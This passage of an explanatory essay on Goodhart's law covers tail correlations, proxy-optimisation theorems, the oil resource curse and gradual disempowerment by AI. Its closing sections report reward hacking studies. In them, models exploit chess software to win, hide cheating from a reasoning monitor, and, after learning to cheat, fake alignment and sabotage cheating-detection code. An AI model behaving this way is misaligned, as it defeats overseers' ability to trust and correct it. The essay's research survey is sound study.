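| Rich, output maximised | 4 | 16 | 64 | 0 | 0 |

In the first three rows, each doubling of output doubles the value of life. An economist with data from only those societies would find that more output is always better. The last society doubles output once more but loses everything the others had gained. Its extra output came from longer hours, while theirs came from higher productivity, which moved their frontier outwards. A real output maximiser would allow some rest, but only as much as increased output.

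Estimates of income's effect on health have the same weakness. Pritchett and Summers found that extra income reduces child mortality, but they measured income that parents and governments spent as they usually do. Parents buy food and medicine because they love their children. If a state took the same income and put all of it into steelworks, output might grow faster, but there is no reason to expect child mortality to fall at the same rate. The estimate holds only while people spend income on many aims, including their children's health.

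Evidence from ordinary growth is still a good guide to ordinary decisions. If the government of a poor country expects one of two tax systems to raise incomes by 10 per cent, it can reasonably expect that system to reduce child deaths too, because people will go on spending their money much as before. We can't use the same evidence to predict what would happen if a government directed every school, hospital and working hour towards output, because no country in the data did that.

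Few governments have come close to pursuing a single aim, and those cases are hard to interpret. The countries that Ranis, Stewart and Ramirez classed as lopsided towards growth did not sustain it, but they may have been unlucky, and nothing suggests that they were maximising anything. China did pursue output by force, but it relied on false information and a plan that could never have worked. A competent government that maximised GDP using accurate figures would differ from both, and we have no historical record of how people would fare under one.

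## What correlation between goods promises at the extremes

Correlations between income, health and happiness are a poor guide to what would happen if a government maximised output. They are more useful to someone choosing among options that already exist. Suppose a charity has to pick one of many school programmes to fund, and knows how much each improves reading. It also wants pupils to become more curious, which it can't measure, but it has good reason to think programmes that do more for reading usually do more for curiosity.

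Suppose that both effects follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) across programmes, with a correlation of 0.8. If we count each effect in standard deviations (SDs) above the average programme, then

expected effect on curiosity = 0.8 × effect on reading.

About one programme in 3.5 million is 5 SDs above average on reading. Such a programme will therefore be about 4 SDs above average on curiosity, give or take 0.6. Only one programme in 32,000 does that well on curiosity, so the charity has found one that is excellent for curiosity without measuring it.

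But it probably hasn't found the best programme for curiosity. Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares ways to calculate the average top score in a list of normally distributed scores. The table applies this to lists of different lengths. The percentages for lists of more than two are approximate.

| Programmes to choose from | Top reading score | Expected curiosity score of that programme | Top curiosity score | Chance that one programme is top on both |
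|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 80% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 22% |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 8% |

If the charity values both effects equally, choosing by the effect on reading alone gets it about 95 per cent of the total gain it could expect from measuring both. If the effects were uncorrelated, it would get 71 per cent.

Expected curiosity keeps rising with reading scores, however high the scores go, so the two goods are not in conflict even though they have decoupled at the top of the list. In the happiness-and-beauty diagram, by contrast, gaining the last quarter-unit of happiness meant losing all the beauty.

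### Why the tails come apart

Sport has many examples of this decoupling. The average player in the NBA, the top American basketball league, is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, but *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2015) points out that many thousands of taller American men don't play in it. The tennis players with the fastest serves on record were good, but not the best of their time. *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* adds a chart of arm strength and grip strength, in which a couple of people clearly have a stronger grip than the person with the strongest arm.

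Hidden trade-offs might explain some of these cases. Very tall players may be less agile, for example. Lewis thinks such trade-offs are common but doubts that they explain every case. The toy model in *Why the tails come apart* produces the same pattern without any trade-offs. Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent. If 10 people are 4 SDs above average in intelligence, about 500 are 3 SDs above. The 10 will probably be close to average in conscientiousness, because there are so few of them, so their two scores will add up to about 4. Some of the 500 will be 2 SDs above average in conscientiousness, for a total of 5. The richest person is therefore likely to be one of the 500.

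The number Lewis calls the "R-square" is actually the correlation between the two scores. As he says, with a correlation of 0.5, something 4 SDs above the mean on one score is expected to be 2 SDs above it on the other. But the R-square is then 0.25, so one score accounts for a quarter of the variance in the other.

Selection can also make two goods seem to conflict when they don't. One reader of Lewis's essay gave the example of American schools that take pupils with similar total scores in a university entrance test. Within such a school, pupils who are better at maths tend to be worse at English, because anyone much better at both would have gone somewhere else, but across the country the two scores are positively correlated. Similarly, a researcher who studied only programmes with a high combined score for reading and curiosity might wrongly conclude that raising one lowers the other.

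In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016), Lewis used the statistics to warn about arguments that one option is best for several goods at once. In his example, Oliver says that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When Eleanor replies that she mainly cares about human welfare, he says that the opera is best for that too. He could be right, but there are many causes to choose from and the link between art and welfare is weak, so it is more likely that he says this because he is fond of opera. We should have the same doubts about a politician who says that the best policy for GDP is also the best one for health, happiness and the environment.

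Lewis says that bias doesn't make Oliver wrong. The same option being best by both measures would be less surprising if there were few options, the correlation were very strong, or a few options were far ahead of the rest. Oliver could also make the weaker claim that the opera does some good for human welfare, which is much easier to defend.

Even a weak proxy can be better than estimating the unmeasured good directly. Suppose the charity asks teachers to guess how much each of 100 programmes does for curiosity, and their guesses have a 0.6 correlation with the truth. The programme they rate highest will be about 1.5 SDs above average on curiosity, while the one with the best reading score will be about 2 SDs above. In such cases, Lewis advises using whichever correlates better with the truth, or combining the two.

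### Noise, and relationships that change

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this kind of decoupling *regressional* Goodhart. Their simplest model is a proxy that equals the goal plus random noise. Options with the highest proxy values usually have both a good result and noise that raises the proxy, so their results are worse than the proxy suggests. This is unavoidable with an inexact measure, but the harm is limited because, in this model, the option with the highest proxy value still has the best expected result.

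In *extremal* Goodhart, the relationship itself is different where the proxy is very high. This can happen because people have fitted too simple a formula to ordinary cases. Suppose that a programme's effect on curiosity (y) depends exactly on its effect on reading (x):

y = x − 0.02x³.

If x follows a normal distribution, the correlation between x and y is over 0.99, and a straight line fits almost every programme well. But y peaks when x is about 4.1, then falls close to zero when x is 7 and to about −2.2 when x is 8. Only about one programme in 44,000 is past the peak, so the charity could study a thousand programmes and see no sign of the decline.

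The other cause is a change of regime, in which different rules apply beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind speed, which changes with height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer. A model that describes wind speed perfectly near the ground could therefore be wrong higher up.

A few unusual options can have the same effect. Suppose ten of a million programmes are 6 SDs above average on reading and 6 SDs below average on curiosity because they drill pupils relentlessly. These ten lower the overall correlation only from 0.800 to 0.799, but they will almost certainly take the top ten places for reading. A charity that picks the top programme for reading will then choose one of the worst for curiosity.

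### When both goods are extreme together

*Tail dependence* is the chance that one quantity is extreme given that another is, in the limit as the threshold for "extreme" rises. The table shows how this chance falls in the original example, which uses normal distributions with a correlation of 0.8.

| Meaning of "extreme" | Chance that a programme extreme on reading is also extreme on curiosity | Chance if the two were independent |
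|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 56% | 10% |
| Top 1% | 37% | 1% |
| Top 0.1% | 26% | 0.1% |
| Top one in a million | about 10% | 0.0001% |

As the cutoff gets stricter, this chance falls to zero, so the tail dependence is zero. The same is true of any two normal variables with a correlation below 1. But a programme in the top one in a million for reading is still about 100,000 times as likely as an average one to be in the top one in a million for curiosity.

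Other distributions with the same correlation behave differently. Suppose we multiply both of a programme's scores by the same random factor, such as the talent of the people who run it, which is usually ordinary and occasionally enormous. Most programmes with an extreme score then owe it to this factor, which also magnifies their other score. In a t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a standard example of this kind, the correlation is still 0.8 but the tail dependence is about 0.49. A charity that knew only the correlation couldn't tell which distribution its programmes followed.

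Tail dependence can also exist at only one end. A reader of *Why the tails come apart* pointed out that different sectors of the economy are largely uncorrelated in ordinary times but collapse together in a crisis. Health, wealth and knowledge may be similar. A war can ruin all three at once, but this is no reason to think they also peak together.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, simulated a case in which a correlation of 0.8 between a proxy and true satisfaction was badly misleading. They compared 100,000 versions of an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it shows. The proxy estimated the user's satisfaction but underestimated how quickly exposure changes these tastes. The best version scored 56,539 on true satisfaction, while the one with the highest proxy score scored only 986, less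 than 2 per cent as much. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple model isn't compelling evidence about real recommendation systems, but it does show that a strong correlation doesn't guarantee a good choice.

### Errors with heavier tails than the goal

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also studied the problem mathematically. They write the proxy as

M = G + ξ,

where G is the goal, in other words true utility, and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the error. They then ask what happens to G among options whose M exceeds a threshold m, as m rises. The answer depends mainly on which of G and ξ has the heavier tail. A *heavy tail* means that very large values, though rare, are far more common than under a bell curve, as with people's wealth. The results below assume that the error is independent of the goal. A *power law* is a common type of heavy-tailed distribution.

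| Goal | Error | Effect of stricter selection by the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | Exponential | Expected goal rises, then stops changing |
| Normal | Normal | Expected goal keeps rising |
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | Power law | Expected goal rises, then falls back to the average of all options |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | Proxy and goal become almost perfectly correlated |
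| Power law | Power law with a heavier tail | Proxy and goal become negatively correlated |

The third row falls because the larger a power-law error has to be to pass a threshold, the further it tends to overshoot. For one such error, options with goal value g that pass a threshold m have an average proxy value of m + (m − g)/1.5. If the threshold is 10, options with a goal value of 0 average 16.7 on the proxy and options with a goal value of 1 average 16. Worse options need a larger error to pass, so they overshoot by more on average, and raising the threshold beyond this point removes good options faster than bad ones.

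El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from such cases. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, selecting fewer than the top 49 per cent of options can be counterproductive, and with 0.99, fewer than the top 14 per cent. The rule is far too cautious for normal errors, which never make selection counterproductive. In one of their own examples, where the goal also follows a power law, the harm began only when they selected about one option in four million.

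Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved two general results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If an independent error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, the goal's expected value returns to its average over all options as the selection threshold rises. They call this "catastrophic", though it means only that selection ends up achieving nothing. If instead the error has a tail lighter than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the goal's expected value grows without limit.

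They study language models trained with reward models, which are programs that score the language model's answers. They tested two reward models and found scores consistent with light tails, which suggests that the errors have light tails too. They warn that the errors probably aren't independent of the goal and that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the usual safeguard of penalising a model for straying from its original behaviour may not help, because very rare answers with enormous scores could raise the average reward a great deal while barely changing the model's overall behaviour.

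### Four outcomes of selecting by a proxy

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that error and goal are independent. It distinguishes four outcomes by what happens as the threshold m rises towards the proxy's highest possible value.

| Outcome | Correlation between proxy and goal among the selected options | Expected goal among the selected options |
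|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Rises to the goal's maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to the goal's maximum |
| Weak | Any | Stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | Any | Falls to the goal's minimum |

"Weak Goodhart" covers both results close to the best possible and results no better than picking at random. In the first row of the table of errors, with the small error that El-Mhamdi and Hoang used for their chart, the expected goal settles at nearly 99 per cent of its maximum.

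The charity's example has the benign outcome. The correlation between reading and curiosity is 0.8 across all programmes, 0.38 among the top 1 per cent for reading, and about 0.23 among those more than 5 standard deviations above the mean for reading. The best reading programmes have similar reading scores, so most of the differences in curiosity between them come from factors other than reading. But as a group they are still far better for curiosity than ordinary programmes.

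For a normally distributed goal and error, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that when the proxy exceeds a high threshold m,

expected goal ≈ m(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

Here, a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance, which is positive if better options tend to have larger errors. With a = 1, b = 0.5625 and c = 0, the proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.8, and the formula gives 0.64m. A proxy value 5 SDs above the mean is 6.25 in these units, so the expected goal value is 4, as before.

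| Covariance c | Expected goal per unit of proxy | Expected goal when the proxy is 5 SDs up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.59 | 4.6 |
| 0 | 0.64 | 4.0 |
| −0.4 | 0.79 | 3.4 |

A positive covariance is better when we compare equally strict selection, as in the last column. The middle column seems to favour a negative covariance, and Majka and El-Mhamdi explain why. If good options tend to have negative errors, an option needs an especially good result to reach a given proxy value, so fewer options reach it.

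The formula assumes that the goal varies more than the error. Suppose true utility is x + y and the proxy counts only x, the measured good. The error is then −y, the unmeasured good with its sign reversed. If x and y both have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, then a is 3.6, b is 1 and c is −1.8, so the expected goal is 1.8m, with m from the measured good and 0.8m from the unmeasured one. With no correlation, the expected goal is m, because the unmeasured good stays at its average.

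Now suppose that y has an SD of 3 and a correlation of −0.5 with x. Each extra unit of x goes with 1.5 fewer units of y, so the expected goal is −0.5m. Stricter selection lowers it without limit, even though every variable has a light tail. The goal's variance is 7 and the error's is 9, so the assumption fails. Selecting on a proxy can therefore do harm without heavy tails if the proxy leaves out a good that varies a lot and tends to be low where the measured good is high.

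Selecting by an independent measured good leaves the unmeasured good at its average, however heavy its tails are. The theorems about noise understate the benefit of selection in this case because the measured good, unlike noise, has value.

Heavy tails are most harmful when the worst options have the largest errors. Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong outcome can be illustrated with schools that report their own results, where worse schools exaggerate more. A school's true quality G follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and in the simplest version its exaggeration averages 1 + 1/G. A school of quality 2 exaggerates by 1.5 on average, and one of quality 0.01 by 101. Among schools that report more than a large threshold m, expected quality is roughly 1/m, so it approaches zero, the lowest possible value, as m rises.

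In the general version, expected quality is approximately (η/m)^(b−1), where η (eta) is the smallest possible exaggeration and a larger b now means that the distribution of exaggeration has a lighter tail. Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that quality falls faster with m when the tail is lighter. But a lighter tail also means that fewer schools report more than m. The fraction that do is also about (η/m)^(b−1), so choosing the top 1 per cent gives an expected quality of about 0.01 whatever b is.

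El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a case in which the goal has no lowest value and selection makes its expected value fall without limit. The errors average zero at every level of the goal but have heavier tails where the goal is worse.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use these results to argue for limiting how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems. They think the strong outcome is plausibly the default, because the errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better one. But the examples of the strong outcome also depend on special conditions, such as bad options having the largest errors, so we can't assume it is the default when we don't know how the errors behave. Their claim that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance is better supported, and the charity that studied a thousand programmes had the same difficulty.

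### The reverse Goodhart problem

Most writers on Goodhart's law expect the goal to do worse than the proxy suggests at the extremes. In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Armstrong asks why it shouldn't do better. Call the proxy U and the true goal V, and suppose that they agree in ordinary conditions but that V starts to fall when U gets very high. Now define another goal,

V′ = 2U − V.

| Proxy U | Goal V | Goal V′ |
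|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 10 |

V and V′ agree with the proxy U equally well in ordinary conditions, and wherever V falls short of U, V′ exceeds it by the same amount. As with almost any proxy, maximising U is not the best way to maximise either goal, but someone who valued V′ would be delighted with the results. Armstrong concludes that if we expect maximising U to turn out badly for the true goal, we must know something about human values that makes them more like V than V′.

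Several readers objected that V′ is rigged, because its definition includes the proxy. One took U to be GDP and V to be human flourishing, which makes V′ "twice GDP minus human flourishing". Nobody wants that, and it is more complicated than flourishing alone. Another compared it to firing at a target and drawing the bullseye afterwards. Armstrong replied that V′ is almost as easy to define as V, since people already know what their proxy is. This is correct but doesn't fully answer the objection, because people usually know roughly what they value before they choose a proxy.

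Another reader proposed assuming that two quantities will be unrelated under extreme conditions unless there is a good reason for them to be related. A correlation under ordinary conditions isn't a good enough reason. By this rule, if a government pushed GDP far enough, flourishing would fall back to its average. The rule sensibly puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims a relationship. But it is unclear what "average" means in a world unlike any we have observed, and complementarity in production, such as the bakery owner's spending on his bakers' health, is the sort of reason the rule allows for.

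Armstrong suggests that the answer depends on how human values combine simpler goods. If a life is only as good as its worst part, a proxy that counts one part will miss whichever part gets worse, but almost any simple proxy will do well if a life is as good as its best part. People who want both bread and butter, or both health and money to enjoy, are closer to the first case. This, together with limited resources, is a reason to expect V rather than V′ when an optimiser pursues one good at the expense of the others.

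Some exceptions are plausible. One reader suggested a goal of x² + y with x as the proxy. As x increases, y makes up a smaller share of the total, so neglecting it matters less. If y is 4, it makes up half of the total at x = 2 but only 1 per cent at x = 20. Someone who practises an expert strategy in a game may be in this position, if the beginner's strategy she neglects matters little once she has mastered the harder one.

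### Choosing an option and making one

All the theorems about thresholds describe selection. They concern the options that remain after those with a low proxy value are discarded from a fixed distribution. The charity's choice doesn't change what any programme does. Manheim and Garrabrant say that regressional and extremal Goodhart can arise from this kind of selection alone, and that intervening in the world allows a different kind of failure, which they call *causal* Goodhart.

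Suppose the results of two school tests are correlated, partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, pupils will differ less in that skill, and scores on one test will predict scores on the other less well. The old correlation accurately described the pupils before the training changed them.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise a similar problem with testing recommendation algorithms on old data. Once in use, an algorithm can change what people want, so its users may come to differ from those in the data. Their simulation included the user's changing tastes in each version's true score, but a company with only historical records has no such score.

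Selection from a normal distribution also yields very extreme scores only when the list is enormous. The top score among ten billion programmes would be only about 6.4 SDs above average, and a score of 10 SDs would take more than 10²³ programmes. An optimiser that achieves such a score has almost certainly designed a new programme, which needn't follow the pattern of the existing ones.

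## How stronger optimisation finds substitutes for the unmeasured good

An optimiser that can design new options can find one that doesn't need the unmeasured good. The bakery owner who counts only loaves spent 4 of his 12 units on his bakers' health because, with the methods he had, that amount produced the most loaves. With a new method, a different amount could produce the most.

### A machine that kneads

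Suppose the owner can install a kneading machine. Output becomes

y = (√h + m)(12 − h),

where h is health spending, as before, and m is the productivity of the machine. With no machine, m is 0. A machine with m = 2 contributes as much as the bakers did when he spent 4 on their health, because √4 = 2. He gets the most bread when 3h + 2m√h = 12. The last two columns show true utility under different assumptions about what people want.

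| Machine's productivity, m | Health spending | Output | True utility if the goods add up (y + 2h) | True utility if people want both together (√(yh)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 24 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 2.08 | 34 | 38 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 55 | 57 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 123 | 124 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2.1 |

Healthy bakers still add to output in every row. But money spent on health can't buy flour, and the machine turns each unit of flour into more bread. With health spending at 4, an extra unit of flour yields 2 loaves without a machine and 12 with the fourth row's machine, so the owner moves money from physiotherapy to flour.

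If the goods add up, the extra bread outweighs the bakers' worse health. Even an owner who counted health at its true worth would spend only 0.44 on it when m is 10. If people want both together, true utility rises a little at first, but by m = 4 it is lower than without the machine.

These machines cost nothing, but an expensive machine can do harm even if the goods add up. Suppose the machine with m = 2 uses up 5.6 of the owner's 12 units each year. He still installs it, because output rises slightly, from 16 to 16.2. But health spending drops from 4 to 0.9, true utility falls from 24 to 18, and his bakers lose nearly as much as they would from a far better machine.

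Some new methods preserve the link between output and the bakers' health. If better ovens double what each healthy baker can produce, output is 2√h(12 − h). The owner still spends 4 on health and bakes 32 loaves instead of 16. Whether the link survives depends on whether the new method works alongside healthy bakers or replaces them.

Health spending never quite reaches zero in the table, because the first bit is extremely productive in this formula. If output were (h + m)(12 − h), the owner would spend (12 − m)/2 on health, and nothing once m reached 12.

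An owner who only shifts his spending among known methods will stay at 4. One who searches harder is more likely to find the machine, and he has good reason to, because keeping the bakers healthy uses a third of his budget. Evidence that an unmeasured good is necessary for the measured one therefore applies only to the methods people have tried.

### Governments that live on oil

Oil has given some governments a substitute for taxes. Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if its government relies largely on income from a resource instead of on taxing what its citizens produce. In Olson's theory, a secure dictator looks after his subjects because prosperous subjects pay more tax, so we might expect a dictator with oil to neglect them.

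Extra money alone doesn't produce this result. In the earlier example, a tax of 50 per cent brought the ruler the most revenue, and even with an oil well he would lose revenue by raising or lowering the rate. Oil makes a difference if he has a better use for money he would have spent on schools, as the bakery owner had for his flour money, or if revenue is only a means of staying in power. Andersen and Ross write in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that most theories treat revenue as such a means. A ruler with oil can buy support he might otherwise have had to earn, by lowering taxes and handing out more patronage.

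Economists and political scientists have argued for years about whether this happens. Many studies had found that countries with more natural resources tended to be less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) challenged them. It used records going back to 1800, allowed for lasting differences between countries, such as culture or geography, and found no sign that oil keeps countries from becoming democratic.

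Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data and came to a different conclusion. For most of those two centuries, hardly any country had much oil. In 1918 Mexico became the first to produce $100 worth per person, at 2007 prices, and as late as 1949 only four countries did. Until the late 1960s, a handful of international companies also kept most of the profits from oil produced outside the West. Governments took control of these profits in the 1970s, mainly by nationalising the industry.

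Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of the oil producers, and at five times the rate of countries producing at least $500 worth of oil per person. The timing fits the theory well, because oil had little visible effect on democracy while companies took the profits, and a large effect once rulers took them. But the world changed in other ways around 1980. A wave of democratisation reached Latin America and then eastern Europe, and some of its causes, such as the decline of the Soviet Union, had little to do with who owned the oil.

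The two sides also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Haber and Menaldo examined 53 resource-reliant countries and classed 45 as unharmed or even helped, largely because most had become more democratic over time. Andersen and Ross pointed out that countries without oil had moved much further towards democracy. Lall later re-ran the analysis with a better method of filling gaps in the data, and the results supported Andersen and Ross. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a review of the field, Ross (2013) judged that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer.

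The evidence on health and schooling is more mixed. *Natural resources*, by Cockx and Francken (2016), covered 140 countries from 1995 to 2009 and found that dependence on resources lowered public spending on education relative to GDP. Their *Natural resource wealth and public social spending* found a similar pattern for health and education in the Middle East and North Africa. But spending can rise even as its share of GDP falls. If oil doubles a country's GDP from 100 to 200 and the government raises school spending from 5 to 8, the share drops from 5 to 4 per cent.

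Studies disagree about how oil affects child mortality. *The resource curse and child mortality, 1961–2011* found that, among 167 countries, those with little petroleum did better at reducing deaths among children under five. *Oil discoveries and gender inequality* linked giant oil discoveries to higher infant mortality. But *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (Smith, 2013) found that after major discoveries, countries became richer and better educated and fewer infants died, but their democratic institutions weakened. Smith studied countries that had not previously been rich in resources, where new money may have made an unusually large difference.

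The ruler's expectations may explain some of the variation. *When Does Oil Harm Child Mortality?* (2021) argues that among non-democracies, oil is most likely to harm children when leaders have short time horizons, because they spend the money on patronage for their supporters instead of on services for everyone. A statistical comparison of non-democracies and a case study of Cameroon were consistent with this.

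Together, these studies suggest that oil harms people's political power more reliably than their health. Smith's countries are a reason not to treat the bakery as a complete model. Oil wealth frees a government from depending on its people's taxes, which weakens one reason for looking after them. The government may still keep them healthy because it can easily afford to, because it wants to keep them quiet, or because the people who run it care.

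### People as an input to institutions

Oil revenue replaces a government's tax base but not its soldiers, clerks and teachers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen if AI could replace all of these workers. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests partly because people control them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people to function. For example, a firm has to pay wages high enough to attract staff, and an army that refuses to fire on a crowd can end a dictatorship.

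As AI takes over more of this work, both kinds of influence could weaken, even if the change is slow and no AI system tries to seize power. The areas also affect one another. For example, if companies no longer need workers, they can spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them, and a government that no longer needs the workers' taxes has less reason to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence. In this report's terms, institutions measure output, revenue or power, and most people's welfare is an unmeasured good that has so far helped produce all three.

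*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of "token taxes" on AI, compares such a future to a rentier state. If governments earned most of their revenue from AI capital, they would have less incentive to look after citizens. The paper concludes that governments should pass the tax before that incentive disappears. But the tax would itself make governments dependent on AI for revenue. It could pay for pensions and hospitals, but citizens would receive them because the law required it, no longer because the state needed healthy workers.

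The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises several objections. People who lose their wages may still own shares, buildings and machines, and AI systems could invest the income for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages heavily. People with money would still decide which films, books and ideas succeed, however many of them AI produced. Since the process would be gradual, societies could see it happening and respond, with AI's help.

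The first objection relies on property rights, which depend on the state. Someone who lives entirely on investments may not recover from losing them, as someone who can still work would after losing her savings. The essay says that only a small fraction of people own enough capital to matter. It says power will probably end up with a few owners, executives and officials, who are unlikely to lose control as well unless their AI systems work against them. By its estimate, everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

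The essay agrees that states lose an incentive to put citizens first once citizens' labour has no economic value, which is the most important step in the argument about complementarity. The disagreement is about whether a small group stays in charge, and even if one does, that helps people outside the group very little.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out conflict. Every feedback loop in them makes matters worse, and society moves towards disaster without meaningful opposition. But people who expect to lose their livelihoods may organise, strike or vote for a ban long before a machine can replace them. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which the belief that a bank will fail makes it fail. The expectation of powerful AI could likewise cause upheaval, whether or not the technology arrives on time.

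This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of a smooth decline, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed, which depends partly on timing. Bakers who strike before the machine arrives can stop the bakery, but a strike afterwards may only delay deliveries.

The comparison with oil also has limits. Andersen and Ross's result concerns dictatorships that did not become democracies, and it doesn't show that oil destroys existing democracies. Canada and the United States were among the eleven countries they followed as oil producers from 1960. A country with working courts and elections may therefore keep serving people it no longer needs. But judges, police officers and officials run those courts and elections, and unlike oil, the AI in Kulveit and colleagues' argument could also do their jobs.

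### When faking is cheaper than baking

An optimiser can also do without the unmeasured good by faking the measured one. Suppose the bakery's manager is judged on the number of loaves in the record book, and each unit of money he spends on false entries adds g loaves to it. With honest baking, he can record at most 16 loaves, which requires spending 4 units on health. If he spends the whole budget of 12 units on false entries, he records 12g loaves and spends nothing on health.

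| Loaves recorded per unit spent on faking, g | Manager's best plan | Loaves recorded | Loaves baked | Health spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Bake | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 1.3 | Bake | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 1.4 | Fake | 16.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Fake | 36 | 0 | 0 |

No mixture of the two does better than the best pure plan, so the manager switches completely when g passes 4/3. Before then, getting better at faking has no visible effect, and an inspector who checked the bakery when g was 1.3 would find nothing wrong. In practice, the first few false entries are usually the easiest to get away with, so most people who fake would also keep doing some baking. Even then, the bakers' health declines along with baking, because healthy bakers don't make it easier to write false entries.

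A faulty score can have the same effect without any deceit. Cross and colleagues describe an AI system that controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes the trains crash. A system that gave the first three settings the same values but valued the crash at 1 would choose the crash. The researchers prove that when people consider no state perfect, any test that tolerates even one wrongly valued state can let through a system that aims for the worst state. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, so checking them all would be hard. The proof doesn't show how likely such an error is.

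### How language models respond to a score

Companies train language models partly by rewarding answers that get a high score, often from a reward model trained on people's preferences. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured what happens as a language model is optimised more strongly for such a score. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its score the "gold" score. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it and optimised a language model for the smaller models' scores.

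The score being optimised kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. When they generated n answers and picked the one with the best score, the curve followed

gold score = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the language model's original behaviour. (It is the square root of a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) With made-up values of 1 for α and 0.1 for β, the gold score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and is back to zero when d is 10. When they used reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself, the formula was d(α − β log d). Larger reward models and more training data made the decline smaller.

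The experiment is still a clear measurement of a proxy that guides small improvements well but large ones badly, though it is old and used GPT-3-generation models. The gold score came from a program, so the experiment can't show when people would have noticed the answers getting worse.

Later models have found more elaborate ways to earn a score. Maier and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers told reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to beat a strong chess program. Winning normally requires good chess, but when the models concluded that they couldn't win by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the software to register a win.

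In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tried to stop a model from cheating on programming tasks. The model wrote out its reasoning before acting and often said there that it was going to cheat, so a weaker model could catch it by reading the reasoning. The researchers then made the weaker model's verdict part of the reward. A little of this training reduced cheating, but with more of it the model kept cheating and stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, so the verdict was no longer a good measure of whether the model was cheating.

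In other experiments, rewarding some qualities has improved others. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained models to be helpful and harmless, as judged by people's preferences. Small models got worse on a range of other tests, but those with 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) did as well as before on tests that included worked examples and better on those that didn't. Bai and colleagues called the larger models' result an "alignment bonus". Many researchers had expected an "alignment tax", meaning that such training would reduce a model's other abilities.

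The bonus may have arisen because the training made existing abilities easier to draw out, rather than adding new ones. It also didn't extend to everything people wanted. Helpfulness and harmlessness often conflicted, since the most harmless reply to many questions is a refusal, so the researchers had to include both in the training.

In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues studied whether training on mathematics improves anything else. Among more than 20 publicly available models, most that had become good at mathematics had not improved much in other areas. The researchers then used two methods to train copies of one model on only mathematics problems. When they rewarded correct answers, the model also improved on other kinds of task, but when they had it imitate written solutions, it often lost some of its general abilities. Mathematics was the measured good in both cases, so whether the unmeasured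 ones benefited depended on the training method.

Harm can spread in the same way. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported an experiment with a model that had read documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They trained it by rewarding it for passing tests on real programming tasks that they knew allowed cheating. Once it had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in situations unrelated to the tests. It pretended to share its developers' aims, went along with harmful requests, and in some trials sabotaged code intended to detect cheating. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but much of the bad behaviour remained when it worked alone on longer tasks.

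The researchers prevented most of this spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model cheated just as readily but behaved much better elsewhere. They suggest that because people who cheat tend to be untrustworthy in other ways in the text models learn from, a model that learns to cheat also picks up the other traits unless the instructions break the association. The experiment shows that this spread can happen, but not how common it is, because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose tasks that were easy to cheat on.

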